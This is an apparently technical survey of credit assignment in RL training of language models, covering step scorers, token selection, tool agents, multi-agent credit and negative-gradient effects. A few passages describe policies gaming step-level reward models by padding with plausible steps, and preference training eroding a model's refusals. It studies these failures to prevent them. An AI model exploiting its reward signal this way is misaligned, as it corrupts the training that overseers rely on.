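| Limit on response length in the test | Before training | GRPO | Tree method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 tokens | 56.6% | 62.0% | 73.6% |
| 4,000 tokens | 74.0% | 75.2% | 82.8% |
| 32,000 tokens | 83.8% | 84.0% | 84.8% |

Finer credit loses nearly all of its lead when the model has a generous token limit. It mainly taught the model to reach its answers in fewer tokens, and there is little sign that the model could solve more problems.

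### Models that score steps

A process reward model scores each step of a response. Guo and colleagues trace the approach to a 2023 project in which people judged every step, and later projects generated the labels from continuations. Once trained, the model can score a step without generating continuations.

*Know When to Stop* (2026) describes VPPO, in which the scoring model finds the first wrong step of a failed response. Training then rewards everything before that step and penalizes the rest. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) summarizes PRIME, which needs no step labels. PRIME trains a second language model on outcomes alone and scores each token by β log(π_φ/π_ref), where π_φ is that model's probability for the token and π_ref is a fixed reference model's.

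The scores are predictions, and training pushes the policy toward responses whose scores are too high. Suppose a scorer gives 0.9 to any step that looks sound, and the reward is the sum of the step scores plus 1 for a correct answer. Ten plausible steps leading to a wrong answer then get a reward of 9, while a correct three-step solution gets 3.7, so the policy learns to add plausible steps.

Rewarding only the change in score prevents this padding, because the rewards add up to the last score minus the first, regardless of the number of steps. *Semantic Consistency Policy Optimization for Reinforcement Learning of LLM Agents* (2026) uses a related safeguard. It credits steps in failed attempts for matching steps of a successful one, but a match counts only if it reaches a later point in the successful attempt than any match before it. Without this rule, an agent could collect the same credit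 repeatedly. Removing the rule lowered the success rate from 93.7% to 90.1%. Neither safeguard helps if the scorer overrates the final state.

The scorer can also exploit its own training. If most steps are correct, a model that labels every step correct will usually be right without finding any errors. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) therefore multiplies the score for labeling correct steps correctly by the score for catching wrong ones, so labeling every step correct earns zero for the steps of a failed attempt.

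Judging steps is difficult even without such incentives. In the 13-step purchase, an 8-billion-parameter judge agreed with the hand labels in *TRIAGE* on only six steps. Zhang treats critics, process reward models and judges as proxies until someone checks them against continuations or real interventions. Jang says labs usually score whole responses because token-level rewards are unreliable. He argues that accurate step rewards would reduce variance in training, since each action's credit could exclude the rewards that came before it.

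### Training only on uncertain tokens

Another approach takes much less compute. It keeps the single advantage but applies it to fewer tokens. In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) measured the entropy of the model's next-token distribution at over a million positions. The entropy was below 0.01 at about half of them, so the next token was almost certain. These tokens were mostly word endings and pieces of code or formulas. Words such as "however" and "suppose", which can change the direction of the reasoning, had high entropy.

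They then trained with DAPO but discarded the gradient from all but the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy in each batch. The table gives average accuracy and response length over six mathematics benchmarks:

| Starting model | All tokens | Top 20% only |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 53.7%, 4,022 tokens | 54.2%, 5,508 tokens |
| Qwen3-14B | 61.4%, 4,752 tokens | 64.4%, 7,628 tokens |
| Qwen3-32B | 66.6%, 5,849 tokens | 70.7%, 7,227 tokens |

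Training only on the other 80% of tokens worked much worse. The method needs no extra samples in training, but the longer responses take more compute to generate and may account for part of the gain. *Entropy Is Not Enough* (2026) reproduced the gain in text-only reasoning, where training on the top 10% or 20% of tokens beat training on all of them. The gain was much smaller for reasoning about images, where a token can matter because it depends on the picture.

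Selecting tokens doesn't show which ones helped, so a good decision in a failed response still receives a penalty. The average update also no longer equals the true gradient. If the model makes an error with near certainty, the selection discards that token, so training never corrects the error directly.

High entropy may also be the wrong criterion. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) found that the 1% of tokens with the highest entropy were mostly formatting or terms like "sqrt" and "times". The 1% with the lowest probability more often included "wait", "perhaps" and "alternatively". Entropy depends on all the options at a position, while a low probability means that the model chose an unlikely one. Guo and colleagues' restriction uses low probability.

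### Turns in tasks with tools

An agent, a model that acts through tools, may take dozens of turns before it receives a reward. In one software-engineering setup that Zhang cites, runs averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. If a wrong call at turn 3 ruins such a run, dozens of sound actions receive the same penalty as that call.

*When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) studied a multi-turn version of GRPO with a 3-billion-parameter model. Accuracy rose, then fell below that of a non-agentic baseline. The model kept using tools about as often, but fewer of its calls ran successfully. The paper proves that the total credit on tool-call tokens is negative whenever incorrect runs contain more of these tokens per turn than correct runs. Suppose four runs have two turns each. Three are correct and use 20 tool-call tokens per turn, and one is incorrect and uses 30. The advantage is +0.58 for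 each correct run and −1.73 for the incorrect one, so the total credit is 120 × 0.58 − 60 × 1.73, or about −35, although most runs succeeded.

A negative total does not by itself make tool calls rarer on average, because a penalty common to every option in a state cancels out. But the cancellation can depend on rare events. Suppose a token in the syntax of a call has a probability of 99% and every option receives −1. Each time the model draws that token, the token's logit falls by 0.01. About one draw in a hundred produces a different token, which raises the usual token's logit by 0.99 and offsets the earlier falls. Until then, correct syntax gradually loses probability, which may be why more calls failed.

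Retries make the problem worse. The model usually tries again after a failed call, so incorrect runs grow longer and contain more calls. Weighting all tokens equally in the loss, which corrects GRPO's length bias, gives these runs more influence than weighting all runs equally would. In 73.6% of batches, this turned the total credit for tool calls from positive to negative.

The paper's remedy, TACA, raises the advantages of tool tokens until their mean is no longer negative, compares runs with and without tools on the same prompt, and imitates calls from earlier successful runs. It improved average accuracy on six reasoning benchmarks by 4.6 points for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 3.6 points for a 3-billion-parameter model. Some of this gain may come from the imitation. Raising the advantages also risks protecting useless calls along with useful ones.

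Credit can be more exact when a program can check partial progress. *ProCredit* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) runs a task's acceptance checks after every turn and rewards the change in the fraction passed. Suppose a user wants one alarm moved and two others disabled, with one check for each. An agent that moves the first alarm but disables only one of the others fails the task but passes two of the three checks. With the paper's scaling factor of 0.5, each turn that completes one of these changes gets a reward of 0.17. Reading the list of alarms gets no direct reward, but each turn's credit also includes all later rewards, so the reading step gets as much credit as the turn after it. Undoing a completed change brings a penalty equal to the reward for making it.

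Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3.5 models on AppWorld, where agents complete tasks across several applications. The table compares task completion with the best of four methods that use only the final outcome:

| Test tasks | Method | 4B | 9B | 35B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar applications | Best outcome-only method | 67.5% | 77.0% | 78.5% |
| | ProCredit | 71.5% | 78.2% | 78.7% |
| Some new applications | Best outcome-only method | 49.1% | 63.1% | 66.7% |
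| | ProCredit | 53.0% | 63.9% | 68.1% |

Adding the final progress to each run's overall score, without crediting particular turns, did not consistently improve on GRPO. The gain came from crediting progress to the turn that made it. Finer credit can also make results worse. GiGPO, which compares steps taken from equivalent states, used the same progress rewards with a discount of 0.95. With the largest model, it reached 57.0% on familiar applications, compared with 75.0% for GRPO. Ma and colleagues attribute the poor result to the discount.

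Tasks without such checks need another measure of progress. For questions with a known answer, *TRACE* (2026) rewards each tool call by the change in a log-ratio based on the probability that a frozen model assigns to that answer. Repeating a redundant call earns no extra reward, but text that merely mentions the answer might raise the score as much as real evidence does.

In *My FAULT* (2026), the model diagnoses its own failed runs, so the credit is only as accurate as the diagnosis. On runs that used all 30 steps, this method gave steps that did nothing 3.67 times the blame they would receive if every step were blamed equally. GRPO gave them 0.48 times that equal share, probably because a separate penalty for invalid actions shifted blame away from valid but useless ones.

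### When one score is enough

Uniform credit works at considerable scale. The listed components of ScaleRL, the recipe in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), include no step-level or turn-level credit. Its reward curves up to 8,000 GPU-hours accurately predicted the results up to 16,000. This shows that training with one score per response can keep improving steadily, though finer credit might still have helped. *Skip-Connected Rollouts for Mid-Trajectory Rewards in GRPO* (2026) cautions that the instability from fine-grained credit may outweigh its benefits over long training.

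Large batches and long training average out much of the noise that finer methods remove, which would explain why those methods help most when samples are scarce. Agent runs take a lot of compute to generate, and their outcome may depend on a few actions among thousands of reasoning tokens. In *Resolving Action Bottleneck* (2026), GRPO with uniform credit often reached a good policy on Sokoban, Sudoku and WebShop and then lost it. Giving tokens different weights prevented the decline or helped the policy recover.

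The case for finer credit is therefore strongest for long agent tasks where a program can verify progress. Even on those tasks, the lead of Ma and colleagues' method on familiar applications shrank from 4.1 points with the smallest model to 0.2 points with the largest, and a 0.2-point lead is smaller than the variation between training runs. On new applications, its 1.4-point lead with the 35-billion-parameter model was also within that variation.

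## Crediting one agent among several

Credit is harder to assign when several agents work on one task and receive a single reward R for the team's result. The simplest training rule uses R for every agent, so agent i's update is R ∇log πᵢ(aᵢ). This update is right on average, because the other agents can count as part of agent i's environment. But R also includes random variation in the other agents' contributions. If ten agents contribute independently and equally to the reward, 90% of the variance in any one agent's reward signal comes from the other nine.

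After a successful run, the update reinforces the actions of an agent that did nothing as much as those of the agent that solved the problem. Over many runs, the updates to the idle agent cancel out if doing nothing is as good as its other options, and they make doing nothing less likely if it is worse. This averaging takes more runs when there are more agents.

### The difference reward

Around 2000, David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer proposed giving each agent its own reward:

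Dᵢ = G(a) − G(a₋ᵢ, cᵢ).

Here G is the team reward, a₋ᵢ stands for the other agents' actions, and cᵢ is a default action for agent i, such as being absent. *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* (2011) loosely describes one version, the wonderful life utility, as the change in team reward that would result if the agent "had never existed".

Suppose the team reward is the number of distinct sites that agents cover. Agents A and B stand on site 1 and agent C stands on site 2, so the team reward is 2. Without A, B would still cover site 1, so A's difference reward is 2 − 2 = 0, and B's is 0 for the same reason. Without C, the team would cover only one site, so C's difference reward is 2 − 1 = 1.

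The subtracted term doesn't depend on what agent i does, so if the other agents stay where they are, any move by agent i changes Dᵢ and G by the same amount. When A moves to site 3, its difference reward rises from 0 to 1 and the team reward rises from 2 to 3. *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* uses the term "factored" for rewards with this alignment.

A term that ignores the agent's own action is also a valid baseline, so subtracting it from the shared reward doesn't change the average policy-gradient update. Ben-Gal and Tong (2026), in *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs*, conclude that credit computed this way can help only by reducing noise. When the team reward is a sum of separate contributions, the subtraction removes the other agents' contributions entirely.

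The alignment holds only while the other agents stay where they are. If A and B both move to site 3 after getting zero, the team reward is still 2 and both get zero again. Agents that always switch after a zero could keep moving back and forth forever.

Under REINFORCE, a reward of zero produces no update, so A and B learn mainly when one of them tries site 3 alone. Suppose each chooses site 3 with probability x and site 1 otherwise. The expected team reward is 2 + 2x(1 − x), and training moves x toward one half, where the team averages 2.5. At that point both average updates are zero. Random differences between the samples then make the two policies diverge until each agent settles on a different site and the reward reaches 3. Two copies of one model that share weights and see identical inputs cannot develop different policies.

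### COMA

The aristocrat utility, also from Wolpert and Tumer's work, replaces the default action with an average over the agent's own alternatives, weighted by its policy. Computing it exactly requires the team reward for every alternative. Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, estimated it with a learned critic instead. Their method, COMA, works as follows:

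1. During training, a central critic sees the full state s and every agent's action.
2. For each agent, the critic takes the others' actions as input and predicts the return for each action the agent could have chosen.
3. The baseline is the average of these predictions, weighted by the agent's policy.
4. The agent's advantage is the prediction for the action it took, minus the baseline.

With five agents and ten actions each, the critic needs ten outputs per agent, whereas a network with one output per joint action would need 100,000.

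Once the state and the other agents' actions are fixed, the baseline is a constant, so it adds no bias by the general proof for baselines. This holds for every combination of the others' actions, and therefore on average, provided the others choose without seeing this agent's action. The proof does not cover COMA's use of the critic's prediction in place of the actual return, and errors in that prediction bias the update.

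Foerster and colleagues tested COMA on small StarCraft battles in which a separate agent with a limited view controlled each unit. These are historical results, averaged over 35 runs, with win rates in percent:

| Battle | Independent critics (better of two versions) | Central critic, ordinary value as baseline | COMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 marines | 56 | 83 | 87 |
| 5 marines | 63 | 71 | 81 |
| 5 wraiths | 57 | 76 | 82 |
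| 2 dragoons and 3 zealots | 27 | 39 | 47 |

The last two columns differ only in the baseline, which added 4 to 10 points. In three of the four battles, centralizing the critic added more than the baseline did.

### Shapley credit

Difference rewards need not add up to the team reward. In the site example they sum to 1, although the team earned 2. The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, divides the whole reward:

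φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every group S that excludes agent i, and v is the reward a group would earn. *ShapE-GRPO* (2026) describes it as the expected marginal contribution when members join in a random order. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) lists its defining properties: equal players get equal credit, irrelevant ones get none, and the credits sum to the total.

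Whichever of A and B joins first gets the credit for site 1, so each receives one half on average. The rules credit the same three positions as follows:

| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared reward | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Difference reward, default: absent | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Difference reward, default: stand on site 3 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Aristocrat utility, all three sites equally likely | −1/3 | −1/3 | +1/3 |
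| Shapley value | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

Changing the default action lowers every difference reward here by 1. The average update stays the same because the credit for all of an agent's actions shifts equally, but the noise in the update changes. The shift also changes which agents appear useful, which matters if an algorithm compares credit between agents or discards negative values.

Calculating an exact Shapley value requires the reward of every possible group, which means 1,024 groups for ten agents. Shapley values can also favor the wrong action. Suppose site 1 is worth 3, site 2 is worth 1, and agent A is on site 1. If agent B goes to site 2, B's Shapley value is 1 and the team earns 4. If B joins A, B's Shapley value is 1.5 but the team earns only 3. Ben-Gal and Tong prove that when the calculation deletes agents, only the comparison between the full team and the team without agent i is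 guaranteed to preserve the team's gradient. Shapley averages also preserve it if the calculation instead redraws the missing agents' actions from their policies.

### Idle agents in teams of language models

COMA can't average over an agent's alternative actions when each action is a whole message, because there are too many possible messages to enumerate. Several methods for training teams of language models therefore score each sample's shared reward relative to those of other samples in its group, as GRPO does.

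Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, studied ReMA, a system in which one agent plans and another carries out the reasoning. To measure each agent's influence, they blocked the model's attention to that agent's message and measured how much the prediction of the next message changed. During training, the reasoning agent's influence rose briefly and then fell almost to zero. The reasoning agent often left its turn blank or summarized the planner's text. After training, the 7-billion-parameter team scored 74.4% on MATH500, slightly below its 75.0% before training.

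They trace part of the problem to dividing each run's loss by its number of turns. Like GRPO's division by response length, this favors short successes, and runs with an idle agent tend to be short. Under their own formula, the division also penalizes short failures more, though they write that it penalizes them less, so the bias favors idleness only in successful runs.

Their remedy drops the division, rewards each message for its influence on the next one, and lets the reasoning agent discard its earlier work and restart. With these changes, the agents averaged 58.4% across seven mathematics benchmarks, compared with 52.0% for ReMA and 55.1% for a single agent trained with GRPO. But rewarding influence is risky because a misleading message also changes what follows.

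### Removing an agent

*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) applies the difference reward to a Thinker that writes out reasoning and a Solver that gives the answer. The Thinker's credit is the team's reward minus the reward the Solver earns when it answers alone. This credit is zero if the Solver is right with or without the Thinker's reasoning, and negative if the Solver is right alone but wrong after reading it. Without the Solver there is no answer to score, so the Solver learns from a mixture of the team and solo results.

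With GRPO as the optimizer, this credit beat the shared reward in 13 of 18 comparisons. On MATH500 it scored higher with all four models, by 1.0 to 2.2 points. On the small AMC23 set, its results ranged from 12.5 points lower to 15 points higher. Each result comes from a single run, and the method used extra computation, so the evidence for preferring it is modest.

*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) trains a planner with several workers. It credits each worker with the team's result minus the result without that worker, though it presents this credit as Shapley-based. The planner receives a bonus proportional to the average of its workers' credits, with negative credits counted as zero. The method adds the workers' credits and the planner's bonus to the shared reward and a reward for valid tool calls. With an 8-billion-parameter model, it averaged 32.6% on four question-answering benchmarks,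 compared with 30.8% for the best earlier method tested, which used the shared reward. On MuSiQue, one of the four, accuracy was 47.0% without this credit, 47.6% with credit for the planner only, 48.0% with credit for the workers only and 50.8% with both.

After training, 13.0% of workers had positive credit and 4.4% had negative credit. Removing any one of the other 83% would not have changed the result. Many of them may have been useless, but some may have found the same fact as another worker, as A and B did. The planner's bonus has a related flaw. If either of two workers could have completed the task alone, neither gets positive credit, so a plan with a backup gets a smaller bonus than one that needs every worker.

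### Replacing a message

Deleting a message can also give the remaining agents an input unlike those they normally receive. *The Trace Is the State* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) instead replaces the message with another that the same agent might have written, and lets the rest of the team finish. This method, C3, extends the use of fresh continuations from single responses to teams. The baseline is the average result of the alternative messages. As with a single agent, the estimate is unbiased only if the system restores the full state, including memory and tool results.

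The later agents have to respond again to each replacement. The reward depends only on the Solver's answer, so if that answer stayed fixed while the Thinker's notes varied, as it would in COMA's baseline, the Thinker's credit would always be zero.

In a two-agent team, C3 ranked alternative messages using four continuations per message. Its rankings had a correlation of 0.69 with a reference based on 16 continuations, compared with 0.73 between two such references. A critic trained on the same runs had a correlation of 0.29 with the reference, and it still fell short of C3 when trained on four times as much data.

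C3 used its eight training runs per problem on two plans with four solutions each. With messages limited to 512 tokens, a 4-billion-parameter team trained this way reached 82.8% on MATH500, compared with 74.5% for a shared group-relative score and 69.3% for a central critic. On GSM8K, C3 and the shared score tied at 93.4%. With a 2,048-token limit and partly different benchmarks, C3 gained 2.3 points over the untrained team and the critic-based method gained 1.2. The 512-token limit may therefore explain much of C3's lead on MATH500.

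Credit is harder to estimate in longer chains of agents. Chen and colleagues split the continuations for the first agent's messages into two halves and compared the message rankings from each half. The correlation was 0.64 in a two-agent chain and 0.01 in a ten-agent chain, where the first agent's alternatives hardly differed in value. The computation required also grows with the number of messages and the length of the run, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026). Of the methods the survey collected, only C3 estimated credit for single messages counterfactually.

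### Team size and noise

Ben-Gal and Tong tested how much noise reduction helps when a router chooses one agent's answer and only that answer earns a reward. Rewarding only the chosen agent can bias credit. If two agents are both correct and the router picks the first 80% of the time, the first agent earns 0.8 on average, even though the team would do just as well without it. Part of its reward comes from displacing the other agent.

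For one of the agent roles, updates based on removal credit had 41% of the noise of shared-reward updates with three agents, 15% with six and 9% with nine. With three agents, training showed no benefit from the lower noise. With nine, agents trained on removal credit beat copies trained on the shared reward in 24 of 30 comparisons. At the highest of the three learning rates in that test, 4 of 10 agents trained on the shared reward ended clearly worse than they started, and none of those trained on removal credit did.

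These gains depend on the estimator. With a learned router, one removal estimate had 15 times the noise of the shared reward after training, because it divided by selection probabilities that had become very small. A version without that division had 0.73 times the shared reward's noise, but adding GRPO's standardization raised this to 1.92 times. The nine-agent result therefore may not hold for teams trained with GRPO.

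### When only the combination counts

*COSAC* (Deshmukh, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) avoids extra graded runs by fitting a regression that predicts the team reward as a sum of one value per agent. It samples alternative continuations from the policies and scores them with the regression. In simulations with two agents, it lost slightly more reward during learning than shared credit did (0.125 against 0.116 on a normalized scale), but with ten agents it lost less (0.102 against 0.125).

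They also trained a four-stage coding team, adding terms for pairs of agents to the regression. Its average reward during training was 0.948, compared with 0.867 under shared credit. One of the ten tasks accounted for 81% of that gain, and in 22 of 30 paired runs both methods ended with the same reward.

A sum of separate values for each agent's choice cannot represent a reward that depends only on the combination of choices. One of their games gives two agents a reward of +1 if their choices are both odd or both even, and −1 otherwise. Using only separate values lost 0.144 in this game, compared with 0.104 for shared credit. Adding a term for every pair of choices reduced the loss to 0.084, but the number of these terms grows quickly with the number of agents and actions.

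A critic can misjudge combinations of actions the team has never tried. Suppose the reward is 1 if A and B turn their keys at the same time and 0 otherwise. If each independently turns its key 1% of the time, they succeed about once in 10,000 attempts. A critic trained only on single turns may predict zero for the joint action. COMA uses that prediction rather than the observed reward, so the first success may earn almost no credit.

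An exact difference reward avoids this error but does not, on average, help the agents learn the combination faster. Turning the key helps A only when B turns too, so the average update to A's logit is 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.01, or about 0.0001, as with the shared reward. To learn faster, the agents have to try the combination more often, which is a problem of exploration. Foerster and colleagues likewise found that the difficulty of exploring together, rather than the central critic, limited how far their approach could scale.

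## What a negative-advantage update does to the probabilities

A negative advantage makes the sampled token less likely, whichever method assigns the credit. The probability that token loses goes to other tokens, and the softmax formula determines which ones.

### One update on four tokens

Let y be the sampled token and Â its advantage. If every token has its own logit, the update from the three-action example becomes

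change in z(y) = η Â (1 − π(y)),
change in z(v) = −η Â π(v) for every other token v.

A negative advantage therefore lowers the sampled token's logit and raises the others, with the largest increase going to the most likely of them.

Suppose tokens A, B, C and D have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3, 0.09 and 0.01, and the learning rate is 1, which makes the steps far larger than real ones. With an advantage of −1, penalizing D changes the four logits by +0.6, +0.3, +0.09 and −0.99. Penalizing A changes them by −0.4, +0.3, +0.09 and +0.01. The table gives the resulting probabilities in percent, along with those after an advantage of +1.

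| Token | Before | D penalized | A penalized | D rewarded | A rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60.0 | 68.3 | 43.9 | 49.8 | 74.0 |
| B | 30.0 | 25.3 | 44.2 | 33.6 | 18.4 |
| C | 9.0 | 6.2 | 10.8 | 12.4 | 6.8 |
| D | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 0.8 |

Penalizing D lowers D's probability by less than one percentage point but raises A's by more than eight. The rest of A's gain comes from B and C, although the sample contained no information about them. Penalizing A spreads its lost probability over all the other tokens, with most of it going to B.

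When a small update penalizes token y, another token v gains probability if π(v) + π(y) is greater than S, the sum of the squared probabilities, and loses probability if it is smaller. Here S is 0.458. A's probability alone exceeds S, so penalizing A raises the probability of every other token. Penalizing D raises only A's probability. As the model becomes certain of one token, S approaches 1, and penalizing any unlikely token then lowers the probability of every token except the most likely one.

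Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, describe penalties as preserving diversity by moving probability to other plausible tokens. In the example, penalizing A fits this description, raising the entropy from 0.93 to 1.01, but penalizing D lowers it to 0.79. Their formulas include an extra factor of π(y), which makes penalties on rare tokens weak. On-policy sampling has the same effect on average because it seldom draws rare tokens.

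### The squeezing effect

In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (2024, published at ICLR 2025), Ren and Sutherland named this concentration of probability on the most likely option the squeezing effect. They proved that penalizing one option in a softmax classifier always lowers its probability and always raises that of the most likely other option. The remaining options may rise or fall, depending on the distribution.

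In an example with 50 classes, when all the classes were about equally likely, the probability that the penalized class lost was spread evenly over the others. When a few classes were likely and the most likely one was penalized, the other likely classes gained. When a class with a probability of about 0.00001 was penalized instead, only the most likely class gained, and even the other likely classes lost much of their probability.

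The last case resembles direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on fixed pairs of a preferred and a rejected response and widens the gap between their log-probabilities. The rejected response often comes from another model or a person, so the model being trained may assign it a very low probability. Ren and Sutherland ran DPO on models with up to 2.8 billion parameters and tracked many kinds of responses, including paraphrases of the preferred one. Eventually all of these responses, even the preferred ones, lost probability. To find where the probability had gone, they fed the model each preferred response and recorded the model's most likely next token at every position. The summed log-probability of those tokens rose from −113 to −63.

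One remedy was to train the model on both the preferred and the rejected responses before starting DPO. This makes the rejected response likely enough that the later penalty does less damage to the probabilities of other responses. After four epochs of DPO, one AI judge preferred this model's answers to the standard method's 69% of the time, and another preferred them 60% of the time.

*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) lists GRPO among the methods that apply negative gradients. On-policy sampling weakens the squeeze but does not eliminate it. Suppose A, B and C are all correct answers and only D is wrong. At a learning rate of 1, their average logit changes (probability times advantage) are +0.006, +0.003, +0.0009 and −0.0099, respectively. On average, A gains about 0.09 percentage points of probability, while B loses 0.04, C loses 0.03 and D loses 0.01, so B and C each lose more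 than the wrong answer does. The pass rate still rises, but the correct answers become less varied.

### Correct responses that lose probability

In a real model, a penalty also affects other positions and other responses. At every position, the model computes its logits by multiplying a hidden vector, which summarizes the text so far, by the same output matrix. An update at a position with hidden vector h′ changes this matrix, so the logits at a position with hidden vector h change in the same pattern, scaled by the inner product of h and h′. Penalizing a token in a wrong answer therefore lowers that token's logit in a correct answer if the model represents the two contexts similarly.

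In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) studied the resulting loss of probability in DPO and called it likelihood displacement. It occurred even when they trained on a single prompt with one-token answers. When they trained the 1-billion-parameter OLMo model to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten runs. Variants of "Yes" were among the tokens that gained probability.

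A two-dimensional example shows how this can happen. Suppose the output vectors are (−1, 1) for the preferred token "No", (−2, 1) for the rejected token "Never" and (2, 1) for "Yes". DPO moves the hidden vector in the direction of the preferred token's output vector minus the rejected token's, which here is (1, 0). Adding (1, 0) to the hidden vector changes the logits by −1 for "No", −2 for "Never" and +2 for "Yes". The gap between "No" and "Never" widens as intended, but only the logit for "Yes" increases.

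The same effect can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to prefer some refusals of unsafe requests over others, and its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. The main cause was similarity between the hidden vectors of the preferred and rejected responses, and removing the pairs with the most similar vectors prevented the drop. Measures based on shared tokens did not identify the pairs that caused the drop well.

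For GRPO, the earlier formula for a group's update gives a condition for displacement. The update follows s₊ − s₋, the average log-probability gradient of the successes minus that of the failures. For a small step, the average log-probability of the group's correct responses changes in proportion to

‖s₊‖² − s₊·s₋.

This is negative if the two gradients overlap strongly enough. Over all possible responses, p s₊ + (1 − p) s₋ = 0, so the gradients point in opposite directions and correct responses gain probability on average. Neither a group of eight responses nor DPO's fixed pairs guarantee this.

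Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*. For each question, they sampled eight responses, applied one GRPO update to a fresh copy of the model, and compared the log-probabilities of the correct responses before and after. Some log-probabilities barely rose and others fell. When they set the negative advantages to zero, many of the gains were several times larger. However, with one of the three models they tested, some correct responses gained more when the negative advantages were kept.

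The smallest gains occurred where the wrong answers were nearly right. In one example, a model had to count the odd primes below 30. The wrong answer listed the primes correctly but ended its list of odd numbers at 27, so it missed 29 and counted 8 instead of 9. GRPO penalized the correct steps as strongly as the omission.

*On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) extends the analysis to models that use search tools. According to its theorem, displacement is worse when correct and incorrect responses are similar and when the incorrect ones have low probability. The effect of low probability follows from the factor 1 − π(y) in the logit update, which is largest for unlikely tokens.

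### Penalizing only what is wrong

Deng and colleagues proposed a fix called NTHR, which scores each token of a failed response by how much penalizing it would hurt the correct responses, then reduces or removes the penalty on high-scoring tokens. Average accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks rose by 0.8 to 2.4 points across five training setups. The largest gain, with a 3-billion-parameter model, came entirely from AMC, a small competition set, where accuracy rose from 35.0% to 47.5%. The changes on the other four benchmarks roughly canceled out. Training without any of the penalties scored 1.3 points below GRPO in the one setup where it was tested.

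Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ResRL*, compare whole sets of hidden vectors. For each prompt, their method works as follows:

1. It collects the hidden vectors of tokens in the correct responses, up to 4,096 of them.
2. It finds the 64 directions along which these vectors vary most.
3. For each token in an incorrect response, it measures how much of the hidden vector lies outside those directions.
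4. It applies the full penalty to tokens that lie mostly outside and a reduced one to tokens that lie mostly inside.

ResRL also multiplies the advantages of correct responses by 0.1. It takes this from a method by Zhu and colleagues that gives penalties more weight than rewards, so comparing the two methods mostly isolates the effect of the token weights. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks:

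| Model | Before training | GRPO | Heavier penalties | ResRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 33.1% | 35.9% | 47.5% | 48.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 42.9% | 53.1% | 52.1% | 57.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 45.1% | 56.2% | 61.9% | 64.7% |

Lin and colleagues describe the result for the 4-billion-parameter model as a 9.4% improvement over heavier penalties, a relative figure for a gain of 4.9 points. With the smallest model, the heavier penalties account for nearly all of ResRL's lead over GRPO, and the token weights add only about one point. The gains also vary by benchmark. On MATH500, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 77.8% with ResRL, the same as before training, and 79.9% with GRPO. In ALFWorld, ResRL completed 86.7% of the household tasks, compared with 74.8% for GRPO and 80.4% for PPO.

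Both repairs assume that a token is probably sound if its hidden vector resembles those of tokens in correct responses. A subtle error in an otherwise correct solution may have a similar hidden vector, and would then be penalized less.

### Penalties without a floor

A token's log-probability has an upper limit of zero but no lower limit. As a rewarded token's probability approaches 1, the factor 1 − π(y) shrinks its update toward zero. For a penalized token, the same factor approaches 1 as its probability falls, so each further penalty lowers its logit by nearly the full learning rate and keeps moving probability to the most likely token.

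On-policy sampling limits this effect because the model seldom produces a token after its probability has fallen, but training on stale samples removes that limit. Suppose a training program samples D once from the four-token policy and penalizes it five times at a learning rate of 1. A's probability rises from 60% to 97%, B's falls from 30% to 2.6%, and D's falls to about two in a million. Most of the change in A and B happens after D's probability is already negligible. A low baseline avoids many such penalties, which fits Arnal and colleagues' finding that a conservatively low baseline worked best off-policy.

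The problem is most direct in machine unlearning, which trains a model to stop producing chosen material. The simplest method just minimizes the log-probability of that material, and it can destroy the model's other abilities. Negative preference optimization (NPO) multiplies each penalty by

2 / (1 + (π_ref / π)^β),

where π is the response's current probability and π_ref is its probability under the starting model. The factor is 1 at the start and approaches zero as the response becomes less likely. With a typical β of 0.1, it is about 0.09 once the log-probability has fallen by 30.

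### Clipping by sign

PPO and GRPO also reuse samples, but unlike the plain log-probability objective, their clipped objective stops penalizing a sampled token once its probability has fallen far enough. With the usual ε of 0.2, a token sampled at a probability of 1% stops receiving a penalty once its probability falls below 0.8%. Clipping removes only that sample's gradient, so updates on other tokens can still lower the probability further.

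Until the clip applies, a token's gradient is ρ Â ∇log π, where ρ is the ratio of the token's current probability to its original one. The update therefore weakens if a rewarded token has become less likely, but grows if a penalized token has become more likely. Clipping does not limit this growth, so negative updates on stale data can be very large. For example, if other updates have raised a token from 1% to 20% since the model sampled it, the penalty on the old sample has 20 times its original weight.

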